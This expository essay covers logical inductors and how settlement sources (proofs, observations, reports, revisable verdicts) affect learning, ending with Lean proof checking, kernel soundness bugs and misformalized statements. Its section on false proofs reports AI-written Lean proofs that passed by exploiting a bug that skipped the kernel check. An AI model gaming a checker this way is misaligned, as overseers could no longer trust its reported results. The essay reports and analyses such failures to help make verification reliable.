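Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which a logical inductor's price for φ stays above 1 − ε. This holds for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computer programs.

If such a program existed, one could find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks through all possible proofs for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin ε and a day after the computed deadline on which the price of φ is at or below 1 − ε.

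If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never finds anything. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below a dollar by non-dogmatism, so the price eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide for every sentence whether the theory proves it. No program can do this for such a theory, so the deadlines can't be computable.

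The argument relies on theorems whose proofs may take any length of time to appear. An observer who sees a price of 95 cents can't tell in general whether a proof will ever appear. If the settlement date is known in advance, as it is for a claim about tomorrow's temperature, the observer can wait until then, and the contradiction disappears. Knowing the date doesn't make the inductor fast, however, as the 31 million rounds show. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how much faster prices could converge if the algorithm used more computing time each day.

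### How regret grows with delay

Online learning, the study of forecasters who make one forecast after another and learn from the answers, does have finite-time guarantees. Most of these limit regret relative to a fixed set of rivals. They are much weaker than a guarantee about all efficient traders, but they give numerical bounds.

Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich worked out the effect of a fixed delay in 2002. If each answer arrives τ rounds late, they run τ + 1 copies of a forecaster designed for immediate answers, and the copies take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, it has the answer to its last forecast, so no copy ever experiences a delay. But each copy learns from only a small part of the data. If the original forecaster's regret after n rounds is at most R(n), the combined regret is at most

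(τ + 1) × R(n / (τ + 1)).

A typical value of R(n) is √n, ignoring constant factors. Over 10,000 forecasts with immediate answers, regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per forecast. With a delay of 99 rounds, 100 copies make 100 forecasts each. Each copy's regret is at most 10, so the total is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per forecast. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per forecast would take a million forecasts, 100 times as many.

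No method can do better in the worst case if the original forecaster was the best possible one for immediate answers. Weinberger and Ordentlich proved this with a sequence that changes only once every τ + 1 rounds. Like *clusters*, it forces the forecaster to repeat the same guess many times before the answer arrives.

Delay increases regret much less if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret in the worst case but only adds to it when outcomes are independent. In a choice between two options, a delay of 99 rounds adds at most 99 to the regret, so the total in our example is about 200 instead of 1,000. Waiting does little harm because each answer about an option is as informative as any other answer about that option.

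In both cases, the effect of the delay depends on the largest number of forecasts awaiting an answer at once. Joulani and colleagues show that this number can stay small even if individual answers take arbitrarily long. If the delays are random, independent and 99 rounds long on average, the expected maximum number waiting, over 10,000 forecasts, is at most about 180.

Making more forecasts a day may not reduce the regret per forecast. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts a day instead of one, and answers still take 99 days. Over 10,000 days it makes 100,000 forecasts, with about 1,000 awaiting answers at any time. The worst-case regret is about 10,000, or 0.1 per forecast, the same as with one forecast a day, because the ten daily forecasts might be ten wordings of one claim. If the outcomes are independent, regret per forecast falls from about 0.02 to 0.013.

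Later work covers delays that vary without any pattern. Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, proved that standard algorithms have regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays and an immediate answer counts as a delay of 1. In our example, D is 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000, so √D is again 1,000.

*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates regret into the part that would exist without delay and a part that depends on how far the forecasts move while answers are outstanding. For scores with a minimum amount of curvature, such as squared error, this gives a bound of order

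min(σ ln T, √D) + ln T,

where T is the number of forecasts and σ is the largest number outstanding. With a million forecasts and 100 outstanding, √D is 10,000, but the whole bound is only about 1,400, again ignoring constant factors. How one scores forecasts can therefore make up for part of a delay.

None of these worst-case bounds helps if delays grow in proportion to time. If the claim from day n settles on day 2n, about half of all forecasts made so far are always unsettled. The bound then grows as fast as the number of forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee that regret per forecast shrinks. The only guarantees left are about the limit, such as those for logical inductors.

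### Five measures for comparing settlement sources

These results suggest five measures for comparing a proof checker with other settlement sources, such as observed outcomes, experiments or judges.

| Measure | Definition | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement delay | The time between the moment a belief is needed and the moment its claim is settled | Determines how many rounds of betting and correction fit into a given period |
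| Settlement density | The number of separate, informative settlements per unit of time | Determines how much the learner finds out in each period |
| Coverage | The share of the claims one cares about that the source will ever settle | Determines how many beliefs the source can correct directly |
| Settlement error | Claims settled the wrong way, at random or systematically | Rewards the traders who were wrong |
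| Selection | How the settled claims differ from the others | Determines whether lessons from settled claims carry over to the rest |

A source can do well on one measure and badly on another. A source that settles a thousand claims on the same afternoon has low density if they all depend on one event, as in *clusters*. A source can also be quick and dense but have low coverage. The convergence result of Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor applies only if all of the best forecaster's predictions are eventually settled, although their model allows for outcomes that nobody ever observes.

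Selection is the easiest of the five to overlook, because it can mislead a learner even if every settlement is correct. In the setting Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor study, the finished computations are always smaller than the ones the learner has to predict. A pattern that holds only for small computations would have a perfect record until the large ones finished.

Waiting doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a source settles claims of the form "this program halts" only by running the programs. It settles a claim as true when the program halts, but it never settles one as false, because a program that is still running might halt later. The settled claims are therefore all true, whatever share of programs halt, and a learner who took them as a fair sample would conclude that every program halts.

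## Letting observations settle claims, and what a false settlement does

A deductive process can list observations as well as theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their framework needs only basic events that are true or false, a language for combining them with Boolean logic, and a process that asserts such combinations over time. The basic events could be the bits of a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict what the camera shows. Some basic sentences could also be about the webcam and others about arithmetic, so that a single market learned about both. Garrabrant and colleagues left developing this idea to future work.

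Suppose the camera takes one picture a day, and bₙ is the sentence that picture n is bright. When the picture arrives, the process adds either bₙ or "not bₙ" to its list. If a lamp lights up every third day, a trader who has spotted the pattern can buy shares in b₃, b₆, b₉ and so on, and each pays out almost at once. As a settlement source, the camera has a short delay and a high density, and it covers every picture.

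Putting both kinds of sentence in one market also lets an observation settle a mathematical claim without a proof. Suppose someone wires the lamp to a computer, and the list contains "b₇ is true exactly when prg(7) = 1" for some slow program prg. If picture 7 is bright, then prg(7) = 1 in every plausible world, even though nobody has proved it. People rely on this kind of settlement whenever they read a result off a screen.

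### What an inductor can learn from a stream of bits

Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor with Solomonoff induction to make precise how well it learns from observations. If a universal computer is fed random bits as its program, the *universal semimeasure* M(σ) is the probability that its output begins with the string σ. M is higher for strings that short programs can produce, because a short program is more likely to come up by chance. It is called a semimeasure because some programs stop producing output, so M(σ0) and M(σ1) can add up to less than M(σ).

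M is a mixture of a very large class of hypotheses about where the bits come from. It *dominates* each hypothesis, which means it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the evidence can therefore never favor any hypothesis in the class over M by more than a bounded factor.

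Now add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the inductor's language, with no axioms about them. Let P∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence that the first bits spell out σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

Suppose the lamp is always on. A short program prints 1s forever, so C × M(σ) stays above some fixed number, say 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), for every string of 1s. The price of "the first n bits are all 1" is the product of the probabilities of each 1 given the earlier ones. Each time the inductor gives the next 1 a probability below 90%, this product is multiplied by less than 0.9. If this happened 132 times, the product would fall below 2⁻²⁰, so it happens at most 131 times in the whole infinite sequence. The same argument works for any pattern a program can generate, though the limit is higher for more complex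 patterns.

The proof uses traders who each have a dollar and buy shares in any string whose price is far below its value under M. If no constant C worked, these traders could get arbitrarily large payoffs in some world while still risking only one dollar. That world stays plausible because the theory has no axioms about the bits, so nothing needs to be settled. The theorem therefore describes the inductor's beliefs before it has seen any data. To learn from the data, one conditions those beliefs on what the camera recorded.

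P∞ also gives positive probability to a set of sequences that M gives probability zero. Each sequence in the set has one bit for every computer program, which answers a yes-or-no question about that program. The answer must be "no" if the program outputs 0 and "yes" if it outputs 1, and it can be either otherwise. No program can produce such a sequence.

These results concern limiting prices, which nobody can compute exactly. P∞ is only *limit computable*. Kusum defines this as being the limit of a computable sequence of rational numbers, with no computable rate of convergence required. The market's prices on day n only approximate P∞, and there is no general way to tell how close they are.

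Randomness causes a different problem. A program must generate the list in a deductive process, but a fair coin tossed forever almost never produces a sequence that a program can generate. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their assumptions rule out axioms chosen by coin toss. They mention that one could add a random bit to the market each day but don't pursue this. Randomness affects the predictions less than the list. M covers hypotheses such as "each toss has an 80% chance of heads", so for such a coin, P∞ conditioned on the tosses so far almost surely learns to predict heads with 80% confidence. But the theorem that conditioning an inductor gives another inductor covers only sequences that an efficient program can generate.

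*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the market construction to random observations. Gamblers bet against a forecaster, which sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit. Each gambler bets on behalf of an *incomplete model*, which describes only some features of the data. For example, the model "every second bit repeats the one before it" doesn't restrict the other bits. For any countable set of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to agreement with every model in the set that the true process satisfies. Kosoy doesn't analyze computing time, so the result is about which forecasts exist, not how to compute them.

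Partial patterns like this one are harder to learn than they look. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed, according to Kusum, that the universal semimeasure can fail to learn that every second bit is a copy if no program generates the other bits, but a normalized version does learn it. Kusum proves a similar guarantee for a predictor with access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. This matters in practice because scientific data often have this form. For example, a rule may connect a patient's treatment to the outcome even though no rule governs which patients come to the clinic.

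### From "the meter read 7" to "the drug works"

A camera pointed at a blood pressure meter can settle "the meter read 7" but not "the drug works". We need *bridging statements* to connect readings to the claim we care about.

If the list contains only readings, the mirror-image argument from arithmetic applies again. The list doesn't mention the drug, so for every market that ends up assigning a 90% probability to the drug working, there is another that ends up assigning 10% and meets the criterion just as well. Adding more readings would not help to choose between them.

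The inductor's prices for combinations of claims can act as an informal bridge. Suppose they are as follows before the trial:

| | Readings fall | Readings don't fall |
|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 40% | 10% |
| The drug doesn't work | 10% | 40% |

If the readings fall, the probability that the drug works rises from 50% to 40/(40 + 10) = 80%. But with the two rows swapped, the same observation would lower it to 20%. Both tables are coherent, and the camera can't show which is right.

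*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian testing works only if it is clear which probabilities each hypothesis assigns to which observations. "The drug works" doesn't assign clear probabilities until someone specifies how large the effect is, in which patients, and how accurate the meter is.

One could define "works" by the readings themselves, for example as "in this trial, the average reading fell ten points further with the drug than without it". The camera and some arithmetic can then settle the claim, but it covers only one set of readings, and a lucky draw of patients could make it true of a useless drug. One could instead keep the original claim and add the rule "if the readings fall that far, the drug works" to the list. But a listed rule has no exceptions, so the same lucky draw would make the market certain that a useless drug works. One could also define "works" by the results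 in an unlimited series of future patients, which is closer to what doctors want to know, but no finite number of readings settles that claim. In each case, a person has to choose the bridge between the readings and the claim, and the observations alone can't correct a bad choice.

### What a false settlement does

Theorems follow from the axioms, so a false entry can enter a list of theorems only through a bad axiom or a faulty checker. Observations can go wrong far more easily. Suppose a nurse records that a patient took a pill, but the patient actually hid it under the mattress. On day 50, the process lists the sentence T, "the patient took the pill", which is false.

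Each day's list contains all the earlier ones, so T stays on the list forever, and its price converges to a dollar just as a theorem's would. The price of everything that T and the rest of the list together imply also converges to a dollar.

Later evidence can't reverse this. Suppose the market is 99% sure that the hospital's blood test works, and the list includes the statement that a working test always detects the drug in a patient who took the pill. If the test finds nothing, a market without T would conclude that the patient probably didn't take the pill. But with T on the list, the test is broken in every plausible world left, so the market becomes certain that the test is broken even though it works. It may then misread every other patient's results from the same test.

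This market still passes every formal check. It is a logical inductor for a theory that includes T, its limiting prices are coherent, and its guarantees about unbiased prices hold relative to how the process settles claims. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that if the process is consistent, an inductor learns to assign high probability to its staying consistent for any period that a program can specify. This result applies equally to a process that lists a false claim, as long as the claim contradicts nothing else on the list.

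A contradiction, by contrast, makes every market meet the criterion. Suppose a cleaner finds the pill, and the process lists "not T" on day 200. No world can make both T and "not T" true, so there are no plausible worlds from day 200 on. A trader exploits a market only if the value of the trader's holdings in plausible worlds grows without limit. Here there are no values after day 199, and only finitely many before then, because each day's trades involve finitely many sentences. So no trader can exploit any market. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this result in passing, in a proof about conditioning.

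For example, the trader who bought "1+1=2" for 50 cents a day would be $99.50 ahead on day 199, and that would remain its highest value. A market that kept pricing "1+1=2" at 50 cents, or at zero, would count as a logical inductor, so one dispute about a pill removes every guarantee about arithmetic. An indirect contradiction has the same effect, such as the one between "The patient took the pill", "if so, the drug is in the blood" and "the drug is not in the blood".

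Double-checking, which usually protects against errors, makes this failure more likely. Suppose two independent observers report on every claim, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the process lists both reports as facts. The observers disagree on about 2% of claims, so after 100 claims the list has an 86% chance of containing at least one contradiction.

The process could reject any new entry that contradicts the list, since a program can check whether a finite list is consistent under Boolean logic. This would guarantee that some plausible world always remains. But the process would keep whichever claim came first, so it would reject the cleaner's discovery because it already had the nurse's record. It might even have to reject a theorem, such as "the program outputs 8", because someone had misread a screen and the process had already listed "the program outputs 7".

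Wrong prices harm a logical inductor much less than false entries in its deductive process do. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Setting every price to zero on day 23, for example, would leave the market a logical inductor. The proof converts a trader who exploits one market into a trader who exploits the other. The new trader ignores the changed prices and makes the trades that the old one would have made. The changed prices alter its total by at most a fixed amount, so its gains remain unlimited. A false entry on day 23 helps determine the value of every trade from then on, whereas a bad price affects only the trades made that day.

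### Settling the report instead of the claim

The process can avoid both kinds of damage by listing "source S reported X" instead of X. It is true that S reported X even if X is false, and two sources can report opposite things without contradiction. The market then has to estimate how likely X is, given the reports.

If the source makes errors at random and at a known rate, simple arithmetic recovers the truth on average. Suppose S is wrong with probability h, whether the claim is true or false. Let p be the share of claims that are true and q the share that S reports as true. Then

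q = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h, so p = (q − h) / (1 − 2h).

For example, if S has an error rate of 10% and reports 74% of claims as true, then 0.64/0.8 = 80% of all the claims are actually true. A claim that S reports as true is true with probability 0.72/0.74 = 97%, and one that S reports as false is still true with probability 0.08/0.26 = 31%.

Noisier reports are needed in larger numbers, because dividing by 1 − 2h magnifies any sampling error in q. The number required for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2h)². The last column of this table gives the number needed for a typical error of one percentage point in p, in the worst case, where half of the reports are "true".

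| Error rate h | 1/(1 − 2h)² | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3,900 |
| 25% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 62,500 |
| 45% | 100 | 250,000 |
| 50% | Unlimited | No number is enough |

The arithmetic requires a value for h, which the reports alone don't determine. If S reports 74% of claims as true, the error rate could be 10% with 80% of claims true, 20% with 90% true, or 90% with 20% true (the first case with both percentages subtracted from 100%). A claim about the error rate is itself a bridging statement, and it has to come from outside the reports, for example from checking a sample of them against a better source.

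A rough value of h can still help. If h is between 5% and 15%, then between 77% and 84% of the claims are true. Kosoy's incomplete models can express such partial knowledge. In one example, a sensor with three possible outputs gives a random one 30% of the time. Each output then has a probability of at least 10% whatever the real state is, and the forecaster learns to give it at least that much. But the forecaster learns to forecast only the sensor's output, and forecasting the state behind that output would again need a bridge.

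A second source can partly make up for the missing error rate. If two sources err independently at the same rate h, they disagree on a share 2h(1 − h) of claims. If they disagree on 18% of claims, h must be either 10% or 90%, and it is 10% if we assume that the sources are right more often than not. But this estimate depends heavily on independence, and two meters from the same factory, or two judges with the same training, may not err independently.

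### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose S judges 1,000 claims. It correctly reports 640 as true and 260 as false. The remaining 100 are false but sound convincing, and S reports them as true. The error rate is 10% and S reports 74% of claims as true, as before. The formula again gives 80%, but only 64% of the claims are true, so correcting for the right average error rate gives a worse estimate than the raw figure of 74%.

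We can fix the total by using separate error rates for true and false claims. If S wrongly accepts a share a of false claims and wrongly rejects a share b of true ones, then

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

Here a is 100/360, or 28%, and b is zero, which gives the correct 64%. But these rates don't show which verdicts are wrong. Someone who knew only the rates would give each claim that S accepted an 86% chance of being true, including the 100 false ones. To do better, we would need to know that S is always wrong about false claims that sound convincing, and we would need to be able to recognize those claims, in which case we would have little need for S.

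More data don't help, and neither does a second source with the same weakness. The second source would agree with S on every claim, so the formula for disagreement would give an estimated error rate of zero.

The difference between random and systematic errors matters even more if the process lists the claims themselves instead of the reports. Traders can't predict random errors, so if the claims are also unpredictable, the price in the first example settles at 74 cents instead of 80, a fairly small mistake. Systematic errors are predictable, and the mechanism that lets an inductor anticipate theorems works equally well for anticipating them. Once traders notice that S accepts whatever sounds convincing, they buy such claims as soon as they appear, and the price goes to a dollar before S has given a verdict.

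### Verdicts that can be withdrawn

Another option is to let the process change its verdicts. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied programs that can revise their answer any finite number of times. Such a program succeeds if its last answer is right, even though its output never shows which answer is last.

Programs like this can answer questions that no ordinary program can. For example, one can run any given program, answer "no" to whether it halts for as long as it keeps running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. This would fix the source described earlier, which could settle halting claims only as true. But no one can tell in general when a "no" has become final, because being able to tell would solve the halting problem.

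Revisable verdicts don't fit the logical induction criterion as it stands, because each day the criterion values trades by the current verdicts. Suppose one new program appears each day. Half of the programs halt, nobody can predict which, and if program n halts, it does so on day 2n. Until then, the process lists it as not halting. The right price for a share that pays $1 if program n halts is 50 cents, and a trader sells one share a day at that price. By day 1,000, the verdicts on the first 500 programs are final, and the trader has roughly broken even on them. The other 500 are still listed as not halting, so the trader appears to be $250 ahead. This apparent profit grows without limit, so the trader counts as exploiting the market even though its prices are right.

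Lower prices would not solve the problem. If the price repeatedly fell well below 50 cents, a more patient trader could buy a share, wait for the final verdict, and then buy again, staking a small fraction of its wealth each time. So no market would meet the criterion relative to this process. The proof that a logical inductor always exists fails here because it relies on the traders' budgets, which limit their losses only if worlds the process has ruled out never become plausible again.

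The process could hold back each verdict for a waiting period and list it only if it hasn't changed. In this example, waiting until day 2n would remove every error. For halting in general, no computable waiting period is long enough for all programs. Holding verdicts back therefore reduces settlement error but increases settlement delay, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how late the corrections tend to come.

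### Evidence that never becomes certain

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the assumption that learning must begin with something certain. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming sure of anything. In Jeffrey's rule, the experience changes the probability of an observation R to some new value r, and the probability of a hypothesis H changes with it:

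new P(H) = P(H given R) × r + P(H given not R) × (1 − r).

Suppose the picture of the blood pressure meter is blurred, and we are 70% sure that the readings fell. With the probabilities in the table above, the drug has a 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% chance of working. Nothing has become certain, so clearer pictures can still raise or lower this probability.

The rule doesn't specify where r comes from or how to combine several uncertain observations. If a second blurred picture also suggests 70%, applying the rule again changes nothing, although two independent pictures should count for more than one. We can instead treat each picture as evidence of a certain strength. Starting from even odds, a picture that justifies 70% confidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so two such pictures give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. But that figure is too high if the second picture is a copy of the first. Someone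 still has to judge how strong and how independent the evidence is, and that judgement can contain the same systematic errors as a verdict.

A defender of certainty can reply that a machine may be unsure what was in front of its camera but still be certain which bits the camera sent. The machine can then take the bits as given and reason about the rest, which settles the report instead of the claim. Jeffrey's side can answer that wires and memory also introduce errors, so no step is certain, and that a machine would need an explicit model of every way its equipment could fail. Engineers deal with much of this by repeating computations on separate hardware and comparing the results. The defender seems to have the better case for stored bits, since such errors are rare and easy to detect. The defender's case is much weaker when the source is a person's judgement, because repeating the judgement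 may repeat the mistake.

Jeffrey called this outlook *radical probabilism*, and Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, has connected it with logical induction. An inductor's beliefs change as it computes for longer, even if it observes nothing new. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow for such changes, yet the traders still make the inductor's prices converge and keep them from being predictably wrong. This supports Jeffrey's claim that beliefs can change rationally without a new certainty to cause the change. But the inductor treats every entry on its list as certain and permanent, so it isn't a radical probabilist about the list.

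### When no feedback is perfect

Demski takes the argument further in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, an essay on how a machine could learn what people want from it. Demski argues that because nobody can write down a perfect measure of success, no feedback about what the machine should do can count as absolute. People should therefore be able to say how confident they are in their feedback. But if they have systematic biases, their stated confidence will be biased too. Demski therefore also wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, meaning the machine can revise its view of what earlier feedback meant.

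In the example of the 1,000 claims, a system might learn years later that S tends to accept whatever sounds convincing. With reinterpretable feedback, it could then discount the old verdicts that this weakness explains. The record of what S reported would stay the same, but the system would change what it infers from those reports about the claims. A logical inductor can do this in principle if its list contains the reports, but not if it contains the claims themselves.

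The system also has to learn how to interpret feedback, and people's guidance on that can be wrong too. Demski proposes that the system should accept correction at every level, including correction of how it handles corrections, and that it should apply what it learns at one level to the others. Without that transfer, it would need separate feedback for an endless series of levels, and people can give feedback on only a few.

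This is a list of requirements, not a method with proven guarantees. In the discussion below the essay, Demski says it is unclear how beliefs should change if hypotheses also evaluate one another, since lowering belief in one hypothesis would affect all those it had supported or opposed. The higher levels also raise a practical doubt, because people often judge a concrete case better than an abstract rule, so their advice on how to interpret their verdicts may be less reliable than the verdicts. A system free to reinterpret feedback might also explain away a correction it ought to accept.

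Reinterpretation also requires some fixed assumption. The verdicts in the earlier example fit a source that is right 90% of the time and a source that is wrong 90% of the time equally well. A system that could revise its view of every verdict, and of every statement about how reliable the verdicts are, would have no reason to prefer the first reading. Demski accepts that we can't avoid all assumptions, and here the weak assumption that the source is right more often than not would be enough. Handling the 100 false claims that sounded convincing would require a stronger assumption, because S was right about 90% of claims in that example too.

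## How fast and how reliable proof checking is in practice

Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a curated database of machine-checked proofs as a deductive process, and such a database now exists in Mathlib, the mathematical library of the programming language *Lean*. Lean is used to write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in the library, from more than 700 contributors. Experts review additions, and anyone can use the results in further proofs. Mathlib is the closest thing in practice to the theory's deductive process, so it serves as the baseline for other settlement sources.

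### What the kernel checks

A person or an AI usually writes a Lean proof as a series of short commands. One program expands the commands into a *proof term*, which is a complete derivation. A second program, the *kernel*, checks the term and accepts the theorem only if every step follows Lean's rules. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the first program doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the kernel has to reject bad derivations on its own. How the person or AI found the proof doesn't matter either.

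Users still have to trust several other things, starting with the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, but an author can add more, and someone who adds P as an axiom can prove P in one line. A careful user therefore has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The standard ones seem about as safe as the rest of mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory, the usual foundation, into a close relative of Lean's logic and back again, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. The kernel or the compiler that turns it into machine code could also contain a programming mistake, and the computer could malfunction. Repeating the check on other machines guards against malfunctions, but not against a mistake that every copy of the kernel shares.

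### False proofs that passed

In July 2026, Lean accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. According to the conjecture, if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one, you always reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. When processing certain complicated definitions, the kernel dropped some components before checking them, so an invalid component could get through. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a sentence that is false in every world. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

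Every sentence follows from "False", so a deductive process that relied on the faulty kernel could have listed a contradiction. Any market would then count as a logical inductor.

The disproof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. Nanoda checked the components that the kernel missed, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The false proof combined the two bugs, so the old nanoda accepted the part that the kernel never checked.

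Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) uses the episode to argue against storing proofs for a second checker, since no second checker was known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the following days, however, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had relied on a false theorem in those cases, but they show that separately written checkers often fail in different places.

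A fixed error rate, like the 1% for the two observers in the earlier example, doesn't describe this kind of source well. An honest mistake in a long proof will almost never happen to match a kernel bug that lets it pass, but someone who searches for such a bug and finds one can use it every time, and can search the second checker too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that developers found very few such bugs for many years, then a burst of them in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

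However, a bug outside the kernel has let some AI-written proofs pass. In older versions of Lean, one command could report success even though the kernel had never checked a finished theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The model need not have intended to cheat, because training by reward reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

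The developers' main remedy is a kernel that comes with a proof of correctness. Under Breitner's supervision, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a proof of "False" if set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine this guarantee. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) therefore recommends also running con-ron, a Rust version that uses a different compiler. Some circularity remains, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct.

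Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so after fixing a bug in the kernel, the maintainers can recheck every proof in the library and remove any that fail. Past observations can rarely be rechecked this way, since nobody can go back to see, for example, whether a patient took a pill.

### True proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

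for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and anyone could prove its negation in a line or two. A deductive process would then correctly list the negation, and a reader who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that Fermat's claim is false.

Mistakes that make a statement too easy are harder to notice, because the checker still accepts the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but under Lean's definition of a period, no sequence could meet this condition. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem had a trivial proof. Other errors come from Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers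 and 2/0 is 0.

How often such errors occur depends on how carefully people write and review the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues took much more care in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), spending ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand and reviewing each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another 7, the audit showed that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. These error rates are for statements awaiting a proof, and finished theorems may contain fewer errors.

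A successful proof is some evidence that the theorem was formalized correctly. For example, the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Xena reports that no human was known to have carefully checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since a random error in them would probably have made the theorem false. But a successful proof is no evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

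Even a faithful formal theorem may not be the one that readers care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who recorded "checked in Lean" next to each title would have settled some claims that Lean had not checked.

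*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The paper also proves that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Such a mismatch would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or build on it. But a deductive process lists only the theorem, and any valid proof of the right statement is enough to settle the theorem.

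### A proof certified in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, had accepted it. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* also found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

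One day was enough partly because mathematicians had already agreed on the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal version of the hypothesis well before anyone proved it, and experts had vetted that version, so nobody had to work out from 17 million lines what Alpöge had proved.

The hypothesis could also be settled before people understood the proof. By November 22, Rubinstein's guide to the proof was 265 pages long, and it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it didn't prove.

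Checking a proof quickly doesn't shorten the search for one, and settlement delay includes that search because it runs from the moment someone needs the belief. A mathematician who needed to know in 1859 would have waited 167 years, with checking taking up only the last day.

AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to turn a proof into a version that a computer can check. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, starting from a theorem that mathematicians had already proved on paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. Some mathematicians now wait for the check to finish before they publish.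 According to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster held back one result about fluid equations in September because its Lean check had not finished.

### Who chooses the theorems

The standard deductive process lists theorems in order of proof length, and no real computer could get past very short proofs. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10⁴⁰ possible texts of 20 characters, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 300 trillion years to check them all. Most of the theorems it found would also be uninteresting, such as long chains of "1+1=2 and 1+1=2".

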